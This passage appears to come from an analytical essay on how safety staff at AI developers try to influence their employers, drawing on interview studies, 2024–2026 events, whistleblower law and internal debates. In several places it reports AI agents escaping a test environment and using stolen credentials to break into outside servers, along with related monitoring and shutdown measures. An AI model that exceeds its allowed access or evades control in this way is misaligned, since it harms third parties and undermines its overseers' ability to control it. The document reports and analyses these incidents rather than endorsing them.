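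Money and immigration status affected who could take such risks. Some engineers had savings or no dependants, while others would have had to leave the country if they did not find a new job quickly. A safety researcher on a work visa may therefore be less able to threaten to quit than an equally skilled colleague who is a citizen. Some people also found it harder to object when they liked their boss, and one found it easier when he worked remotely and cared less what his manager thought.

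Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time, and his concerns were not about that job. Most were contractors or worked for smaller or non-technology firms, so they probably had fewer sympathetic colleagues than safety staff at AI developers do.

### How common the obstacles are

Interviews are useful for showing how an obstacle arises. When people at different companies describe the same sequence of a fixed launch date, a late review and a hurried compromise, the sequence is probably real. But interviews can't show how many launches follow it. Widder and colleagues say their results can't show how common a concern is, because people with concerns chose to take part. They add that hindsight may have affected what participants remembered.

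Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The most frightened employees may have stayed away, but those with nothing to complain about may have too, so the direction of the bias is hard to determine.

Surveys are better than interviews for measuring how common an experience is. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. But the regret could be about anything from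 an annoying advertisement to a dangerous product.

It is even harder to learn what difference the ethics staff made. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so the public may never hear about the staff's biggest successes, even though the news covers their failures. An ethics worker who tells an interviewer that she stopped a product may not know whether the company would have dropped it anyway. Researchers could learn more by interviewing her, the product manager and the executive who made the decision separately.

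Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and six replied. Only one of the six had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but their answers suggest that ethics staff could be more isolated than they realise.

### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible-AI work mostly depended on individual advocates who improvised. Since 2023, more studies have described specialist jobs, written policies, review committees and checks for bias when a team first defines its problem. Some employees now have targets for documenting how they evaluate models, a task that once depended on volunteers.

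In one study in the review, 26 people gave interviews in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Repeat interviews with the same people are better evidence of change than a comparison between different groups, but they still show only what people perceived.

More than 120 of the 161 papers nonetheless reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe small teams, short deadlines and resistance from leaders when the work would delay a launch. Review boards often lacked clear authority. Companies seem to have made more progress in assigning people to responsible-AI work than in giving them the power to do it.

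The count of 120 papers combines all the years, so it can't show whether the problem has become less common. Most of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. A hundred interview studies that agree are stronger evidence than one, but they could all share a bias if people who feel ignored are more willing to be interviewed.

Deng and colleagues found that generative AI was still understudied, and called for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. At least some people at such companies are willing to be interviewed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews from August and September 2025, including interviews with seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left. But the interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research, and did not set out to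 study how much influence safety staff have. Applying the earlier findings to safety staff therefore depends mainly on how similar the jobs are.

### Safety work that also improves the product

Kate, another PhD student who had worked in AI ethics, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Ethics staff often had to stretch this argument, but it is true of a safety researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably.

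All four obstacles should be weaker for her. She needs less authority, because product managers already want her results. Her work is part of training the model, so she doesn't first see the model four weeks before launch. Customers notice when she succeeds, so her success shows up in the measures executives already use. After a reorganisation, a new manager will probably want her to carry on. An evaluator whose findings can only delay a release is in much the same position as the reviewer of the hiring tool, except that the evaluator's employer has publicly promised to do the tests.

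The overlap between safety work and the product can influence which problems people work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly studying problems, or publicising findings, that could put off customers or attract regulation. It cites lawsuits over harm from chatbots as evidence. The lawsuits show that the harm deserves study, but not that companies deliberately avoided studying it. According to *Whose Safety?*, 72% of safety papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. These subjects are useful to companies, but they also suit researchers who like technical problems, so the figure does not show that commercial pressure narrowed the field.

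Customers may also stop caring about further improvement before the model is safe enough. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and causes serious harm in 0.01% of them, or 100 a day. Cutting that rate to 0.001% would prevent 90 harmful actions a day, but a customer who gives the model 50 tasks a day would probably not notice. The researcher would then have to argue for further work on safety grounds, perhaps for the first time in years, to managers who are used to hearing her talk about quality.

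Deng and colleagues report similar worries about using profit to justify responsible-AI work. Some companies adopted ethical practices only when they suited the business, and practitioners thought arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

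## The public record: safety staff at frontier AI developers

The ethics staff in those interviews mostly spoke under pseudonyms. Some people at frontier AI developers have argued with their employers under their own names, and the employers have sometimes answered. Each episode is a single case, and any change that followed may have happened for reasons unrelated to the employee's argument.

### OpenAI in 2024

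In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had published neither the total nor a yearly amount, so outsiders could not work out how far it had fallen short of its promise.

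Within weeks OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. Many of its members already sat on the board, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model. A committee that can question other people's research does not replace a team that was doing its own.

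Staff got a clearer result on exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon said that it would release past employees from the agreements and, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, that it was removing some of the more onerous language. This concession cost the company little, and former employees could check whether they had been released, whereas computing power was expensive and only insiders knew who was getting it.

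That spring OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team. By his account, the company's main official reason was that he had leaked a planning document, which he had shown to outside researchers six months earlier. He said the company also told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason it dismissed him instead of just warning him.

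In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism and to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI withheld their name.

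OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal, but the signatories had also asked for a way to raise concerns with someone outside the company. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed, gave OpenAI credit for changing its exit agreements. But he said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

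### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Leike moved to Anthropic, which had then committed to pausing if its protections fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Both versions of the policy are public, but neither shows who argued for the change. Policy staff help write such frameworks, so some of the people who drafted the weaker version presumably cared a great deal about safety. They may have lost an argument with executives, or they may have decided that Anthropic would never keep the old promise while its rivals carried on, and that it was better to have no promise than one the company would break.

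Anthropic did pause some work that summer, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Nolan writes that the company took steps to pause training. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions only a pause in some evaluations, which would have been a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic. The company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

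Withdrawing the commitment therefore did not stop Anthropic from slowing down. But executives now decided when to pause, how much work to stop and when to resume. A researcher who thought they had resumed too early had no rule to cite.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" this automation. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not list the tools, but they would presumably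 include a way for rivals to check that the others were slowing down too.

Published counts of signatories differ because people kept signing. Stan reported 1,134 on the first day, the statement's site showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and Nolan reported more than 1,300 in September.

Many of the signatories were people an internal change agent would normally try to persuade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement.

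The rise from 13 signatories in 2024 to more than 1,100 in 2026 is weak evidence of greater courage. The 2024 signatories asked their own employers to give something up, and those still at OpenAI hid their names. The 2026 document asked only the government to act, and an engineer could sign it alongside her chief executive. Ethan Burris's work on how managers rate people who speak up suggests that this kind of speaking up is safe, because it supports a position the company already holds.

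The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and she can see from a public list of names that she isn't. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the reason for going to a government was that no company was willing to stop by itself. Schulman also wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for Washington. This proposal would have committed the signatories' own employers to act, but it appears only in his personal comment.

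An executive can support building the tools for a slowdown and later oppose using them. On 11 September, Altman's staff learned a little more about his position. Citing Bloomberg, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a recent staff meeting he had discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival companies. By then, one resignation had attracted far more attention than the statement.

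### One researcher leaves and two stay

On about 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was not on the safety staff; he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

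Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He also said that private companies should not make decisions of this kind alone. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial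 pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic when Nolan reported their remarks, and neither Nolan nor Stanciuc mentions any attempt to silence them. This counts in the company's favour, since few employers would let senior staff talk about their product this way a few weeks before a share offering. It may also mean that such talk poses little threat to the company. Neither man publicly asked Anthropic to do anything by a particular date. Hirschman's licensed doubters in the Johnson administration were also free to object to the war, and their colleagues had learned to expect it.

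By agreeing with Coxon from inside, Hubinger and Marks probably made his warning much more persuasive. Readers could have dismissed a young researcher who had just quit, but that was harder when the head of the relevant department agreed with him. Without Coxon's exit, Hubinger and Marks's views might have reached only the people who already followed them. Nobody appears to have planned this, so it resembles a radical flank effect more than the deliberate cooperation between French activist groups.

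The effects outside the company are easier to see than those inside. Coxon was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. This may overstate the post's influence, since it had been published only a few days earlier and senators had also had about six weeks to read about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

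### Three dismissals

Those break-ins had begun to affect safety staff directly. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August.

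On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers responded in a public four-page letter to the company's safety committees. They denied leaking anything to The Information, a news site that had reported worries about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.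 The next day, OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and repeated that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them.

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this aloud and not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
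| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake |
| Balesni | He believes it was putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of material before sharing it |

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI sent reporters an internal memo that praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not say which policies the researchers had broken or what information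 they had mishandled. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no sign of an independent review of either account.

All three had posted in September about safety or about pacing frontier AI development. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because hundreds of their colleagues across the industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a statement on the same subject. If speaking up about safety were enough to lose a job at OpenAI, many more people would have lost theirs. Unlike most of the signatories, Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders who could check what the company said about its accident.

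OpenAI may have had a clear rule that all three broke, or a vague one that it enforced against people it had stopped trusting. The researchers wrote that internal policies on the incident "were being developed in real time", which makes the second possibility easier to believe, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The best test would be to check whether employees who had shared similar material with METR, but had not posted about safety, kept their jobs. If they did, the company's explanation would look much weaker. Only OpenAI or an investigator with access to its records could run that test.

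The effect on colleagues does not depend on the reason. Wang wrote that the message to people still at OpenAI was that they "could be next, without being told why". Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews that people learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to others. A researcher who doesn't know exactly which rule Korbak broke can't be sure of avoiding it, so she will probably share less with every outside evaluator, including things OpenAI would have been happy for her to share.

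The three asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, protect open discussion and keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. OpenAI said it agreed. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the auditors have arrived, and their arrival or absence would be a better guide to the company's intentions than either side's statements about the dismissals. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to give METR less access.

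This resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal. In both years, OpenAI removed people who worked on safety over information shared outside the company, and those people believed the real reason was something else. Two episodes could be a coincidence, particularly as safety researchers' work gives them more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, which puts them at risk of breaking confidentiality rules.

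### The writer of the safety reports

David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products. In early October he resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's account of the essay, found no reported connection with the three dismissals.

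Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run themselves like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough backup systems that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. He wrote that in his time at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

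Morone and Woodhouse had made much the same argument about dangerous technologies decades earlier, but Robinson had seen the method from the inside. He was also unusually frank about failing to change it. He wondered whether he should have stayed and fought, then said that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Nobody had to overrule him, because the release schedule left little time to argue for such changes.

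This is a problem for Meyerson's advice. Waiting for an opening, finding allies and testing an objection on trusted colleagues all take time that someone writing the safety report for next month's launch may not have. Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security in its testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company answered Robinson's concern about safeguards fairly well but mostly did not address his concern about culture. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone.

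### What the law protects

None of these people could count on the law to protect them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, offers the most specific protection in the United States. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe what she reported is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

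The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Coxon trained models and posted on X, so he would probably have met neither condition. Korbak's job probably qualified, but METR is not one of the listed recipients.

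If he had also reported a danger of the required kind to a manager, he might have a claim. He would first have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. Such a case could reveal the details that the company has not made public.

The Act also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and to inform directors every quarter. This meets part of what "A Right to Warn" called for. The letter also called for protection for going public as a last resort and for an independent organisation that could receive reports, but the Act provides neither.

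European law gives more protection to workers who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. A worker can go to the press if earlier reports brought no proper response, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. But she has to be reporting a breach of the Act, and a reckless decision may not be one. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, employment law protects some disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety. The conditions are stricter for telling the press than for telling the employer.

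Anthropic's share offering gave its staff another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars companies listed in the United States from firing employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to federal agencies, Congress or their own supervisors. An Anthropic evaluator who accuses the company of misleading investors about a model's dangers may therefore be better protected than one who warns of dangers that investors already know about.

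### What made OpenAI slow down

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. If safety staff brought this about, it was their largest known success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, and new rules for alerts | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
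| 28 September | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers had raised concerns about the model |
| 18 November | Published new rules for training, internal use and release | All of the above |

The delay in September is the best evidence for staff influence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributes it to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. Evaluators hope for this outcome, in which a problem they report before a launch delays it. But OpenAI announced the delay the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had good reason to look careful.

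The other steps correspond more closely to the accidents than to anything staff had publicly asked for. Staff had asked in July for government tools to pace the whole industry, but in August OpenAI introduced a set of alarms. Fortune (2026) reported that automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff would then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they had to pause the run immediately.

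OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet binding itself.

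The November rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* are firmer. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and must review each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

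The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds. Under the August procedure, up to an hour could pass between a worrying action and a decision to stop, so the switch was never the slow part. For the one kind of failure the automatic stop covers, an engineer no longer has to decide at three in the morning whether to interrupt an expensive run, and a safety researcher no longer has to persuade anybody to do it.

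Before OpenAI could write rules banning internet access during training, someone had to notice what its agents had done, work out how, and propose a remedy that executives would accept. That was largely the job of safety and security staff. The ban is an obvious response to models that broke out through the internet, and it looks like a company reacting to its last accident, much as American nuclear regulators used to. Two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in lost their jobs seven weeks before the company published the rules.

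Employees could also put pressure on the company simply by being unhappy. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, linked the August pause to how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without it. That pressure is what Hirschman calls the threat of exit. Nolan also cites staff concern as part of the reason for that summer's pauses at both companies.

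Outside pressure was growing over the same months. Several Australian government bodies learned that OpenAI's agents had been in their websites, and OpenAI said searching its records for more such cases was costing over $500,000 a day, or about $45 million over three months. That expense gave executives a financial reason to prevent the next incident, whatever the safety team thought. A pause in training may also have helped the business by freeing some chips for paying customers, which would have made the pause cheaper than it looked. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan.

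The pauses were also short. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It also dissolved its Preparedness team that month.

Probably no single cause was enough. The incidents explain the timing and most of the content of OpenAI's rules, and the prospect of regulation explains why the company was so keen to publish them. Staff influence was probably greatest on the details and on the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. The other developers had incidents and worried employees too, so comparing their rules with OpenAI's would help to separate the causes. If the incidents mattered most, companies that had different kinds of incident should have written different rules. Anthropic's models, for example, got out because someone had accidentally given them internet access.

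### Who gets into the record

In these cases, companies gave way most readily on things that required little of them, such as exit agreements, hotlines and support for a future international effort. They changed how they trained models after something had gone wrong. The only known product delay prompted by researchers' concerns came during a public scandal, which may have made the delay much easier to get. The staff who lost their jobs had handled specific information about the company, while those who talked publicly about human extinction kept theirs.

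All of this evidence comes from cases that reached the newspapers, usually because somebody resigned, lost a job or published a letter. If an evaluator persuades a product manager over lunch to wait a week, the press doesn't hear about it. The evaluator may have signed an agreement that forbids talking to reporters, and boasting about the success could make the product manager harder to persuade next time.

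The public record could hide how often safety staff succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that safety staff at one company raise 100 serious objections in a year. Ten become public, and the company gives way on two of those. If it also quietly accepts 50 of the other 90, staff succeed 52% of the time. If it quietly accepts only ten, they succeed 12% of the time. Newspaper readers would see the same ten conflicts and two successes in either case.

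So the missing cases may include failures as well as successes. An employee who raises a concern, hears nothing and drops it leaves as little trace as one who wins. The cases that do become public have often passed through a press office. Companies choose which of their decisions to announce, and OpenAI had good reason to say publicly that it had listened to its researchers in September.

The public record is mostly about OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta appear as employers of people who signed statements, but almost nothing is public about what their safety staff asked for in 2026 or whether they got it. Those companies may handle objections better, their staff may be quieter, or reporters may have better contacts elsewhere.

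A few of the quiet cases should soon appear in the public record. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly report on disclosures to the state by covered employees. The report will cover only people who gave up on persuading their colleagues and went to the government.

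## Testimony and argument: staying, speaking out or leaving

Safety researchers disagree openly about whether they should work at frontier AI developers. Some recommend working quietly inside, some want insiders to state their fears in public, and others think insiders should leave. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these researchers write. Testimony from both those who stayed and those who left calls for some caution, because the first group draws a salary from the developers and the second may need to believe that they were right to go.

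### What ten people can get

Buck Shlegeris makes the case for staying under bad conditions in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He works at Redwood Research, which studies safety measures that AI companies could adopt cheaply. He imagines a company in a great hurry, whose leaders occasionally mention AI risk but don't take seriously the danger that a model might work against them. Ten employees do take it seriously. They can start projects without much permission, as people at startups often can, but they have little political capital for getting colleagues to do unwelcome things.

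In this situation, the ten employees keep their jobs only while tolerating them is less trouble for the company than firing them. Whatever they introduce has to require few resources, and it can't make their colleagues' work harder, or the colleagues would get rid of it. Shlegeris still thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially. He expects far more worried people to be outside the company than inside, and wants those outside to do research that the ten could use.

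One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost anything useful affects other people's work, and that even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting somebody. Others pointed out that the company might stop hiring people who worry about AI, or give its most important project to a small trusted group, which could leave the ten with their jobs but without their influence.

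They also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the ten with 3% of the company's computing power. The Google commenter guessed that they would get about 0.3%, although ten people would be 1% of a thousand researchers, because the company would value their work less than other people's. He thought they could still do useful research with that. Another commenter suspected that 3% was more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. That promise averaged 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company now had ten times as much, 3% of it would be six times that yearly average.

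In the hospitals Kellogg studied, residents resisted extra work even though the directors backed the change, which supports Shlegeris's view of burdens. The ten employees he describes have no such backing, so they would probably get only measures that nobody minds. Those could be worth having, but they may not include the most important ones.

### Informed audiences

Shlegeris also thinks this kind of work can be good for a person's judgement. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) contrasts moderates, who try to get companies to make fairly cheap changes, with radicals, who campaign for costly restrictions on AI. Moderates spend their time with AI company staff, who know the subject and notice weak arguments. Moderates also ask for specific changes and can see whether companies make them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less, so he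 thinks radicals can get away with slogans.

He doesn't think the advantage shows that the moderates' strategy is right, and he agrees that they can become too friendly with the companies. He works outside the companies himself and thinks that working inside one carries "substantial risks" to a person's judgement, so his argument supports advising a company from outside better than it supports joining one.

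Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, replied that moderates get their position by believing things that sound reasonable. He cited a forecast from about 2021 whose middle estimate for human-level AI was 2050. Another commenter answered that a person can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who fears extinction and works at Anthropic, is an example.

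An informed audience is good at checking facts, but it may have its own blind spots. AI company staff have a reason to look harder for flaws in the case for a delay than in the case for a launch. Talking to expert nuclear strategists made Carol Cohn less afraid of nuclear war without giving her any evidence that it had become less likely.

### Speaking while staying

Some critics would accept a worried researcher working at an AI developer if she said publicly that she would prefer all the developers to stop. They argue that legislators are confused because companies say AI is dangerous but keep building it. A politician may conclude that the companies don't mean it, or that they are asking for money. An employee who says "please stop all of us, including me" is much harder to misread. She also isn't asking her employer to fall behind its competitors, because the same rule would bind every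 company.

People who prefer to work quietly argue that a public statement achieves nothing if nobody notices it, and that if people do notice, it may annoy the executives the researcher hopes to influence. Those executives may start to see safety staff in general as troublemakers. A memo to colleagues could change minds inside the company with less embarrassment. Researchers who want permission to give interviews also learn to choose their words. They may say "self-exfiltration" when they mean that a model escapes from the data centre, because the phrase is less likely to end up in a headline.

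In 2025 a safety researcher at one developer doubted that even 50 of the industry's thousands of employees would publicly call for a halt. He also doubted that their signatures would do much to sway politicians, since eminent scientists had already called for one. His opponent, a campaigner for a halt who did not work at any of the developers, thought that 12 respected people inside one company could gradually make the view acceptable there. Both could be right, because the campaigner expected the signatures to change opinion inside the companies before they influenced politicians.

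*Pacing the Frontier* called only for the tools to make a slowdown possible, so its many signatures don't show how many people would sign a call to stop. Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs after publicly supporting Jacob Coxon's warning, but their company's leaders say they are worried too. By Ethan Burris's distinction, the same statement can be supportive at one company and challenging at another, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a developer that opposes regulation. Centola's experiment on tipping points also doesn't settle whether 12 people are enough, because they would be a quarter of a 48-person safety team but a tiny part of the company.

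Some advocates of speaking out also want outsiders to doubt the motives of researchers who stay silent. This could make a public call for a ban less informative, because a legislator learns little from the signatures of researchers who signed so their friends wouldn't think less of them. Silence is also ambiguous, because some safety researchers think a ban would be unworkable or badly designed and so have no reason to call for one.

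A few people have changed their minds. One former OpenAI researcher used to favour quiet influence but came to prefer speaking openly, after recalling a fear of angering people there even when leaving would have been no great loss. Another researcher signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause but later thought it had been premature. In this researcher's view, a pause might do more good once there is clearer evidence of danger and better AI to help with the research.

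### Leaving, or never joining

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that safety researchers at the leading companies do more harm than good. One reason is safety-washing, which means using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and lobby politicians. Ellen also argues that the team's methods for inspecting and controlling models can make those models easier to sell, and that its findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.

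Ellen also worries about how the job affects employees. Managers can move them to work they never agreed to do, and they must then comply or lose their jobs. They also work long hours among people who get the same kind of pay from the same employer. Ellen's evidence for this is weak: a safety researcher offered to read Ellen's long outline of the problem and never got round to it. David Robinson's account of colleagues too busy to consider big changes at OpenAI supports the point better.

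Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, made a similar appeal in October 2026. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. In it, he admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings. He called this "motivated reasoning" and said it let him continue the work he loved. He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

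Bengio's confession supports Ellen's worry about judgement, but it also complicates the advice to leave. He worked mainly at a university and still deceived himself, without an AI company's salary or office. A researcher who leaves for a nonprofit may become just as attached to her new work. Bengio also changed his mind while still doing the research, which suggests that striking new evidence can sometimes overcome such attachment.

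Money still makes leaving harder and affects whom people believe. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares counters the suspicion that his warning was marketing and is evidence that he was sincere, but it is little evidence that he was right. Four months is also a short time to learn how a company makes decisions.

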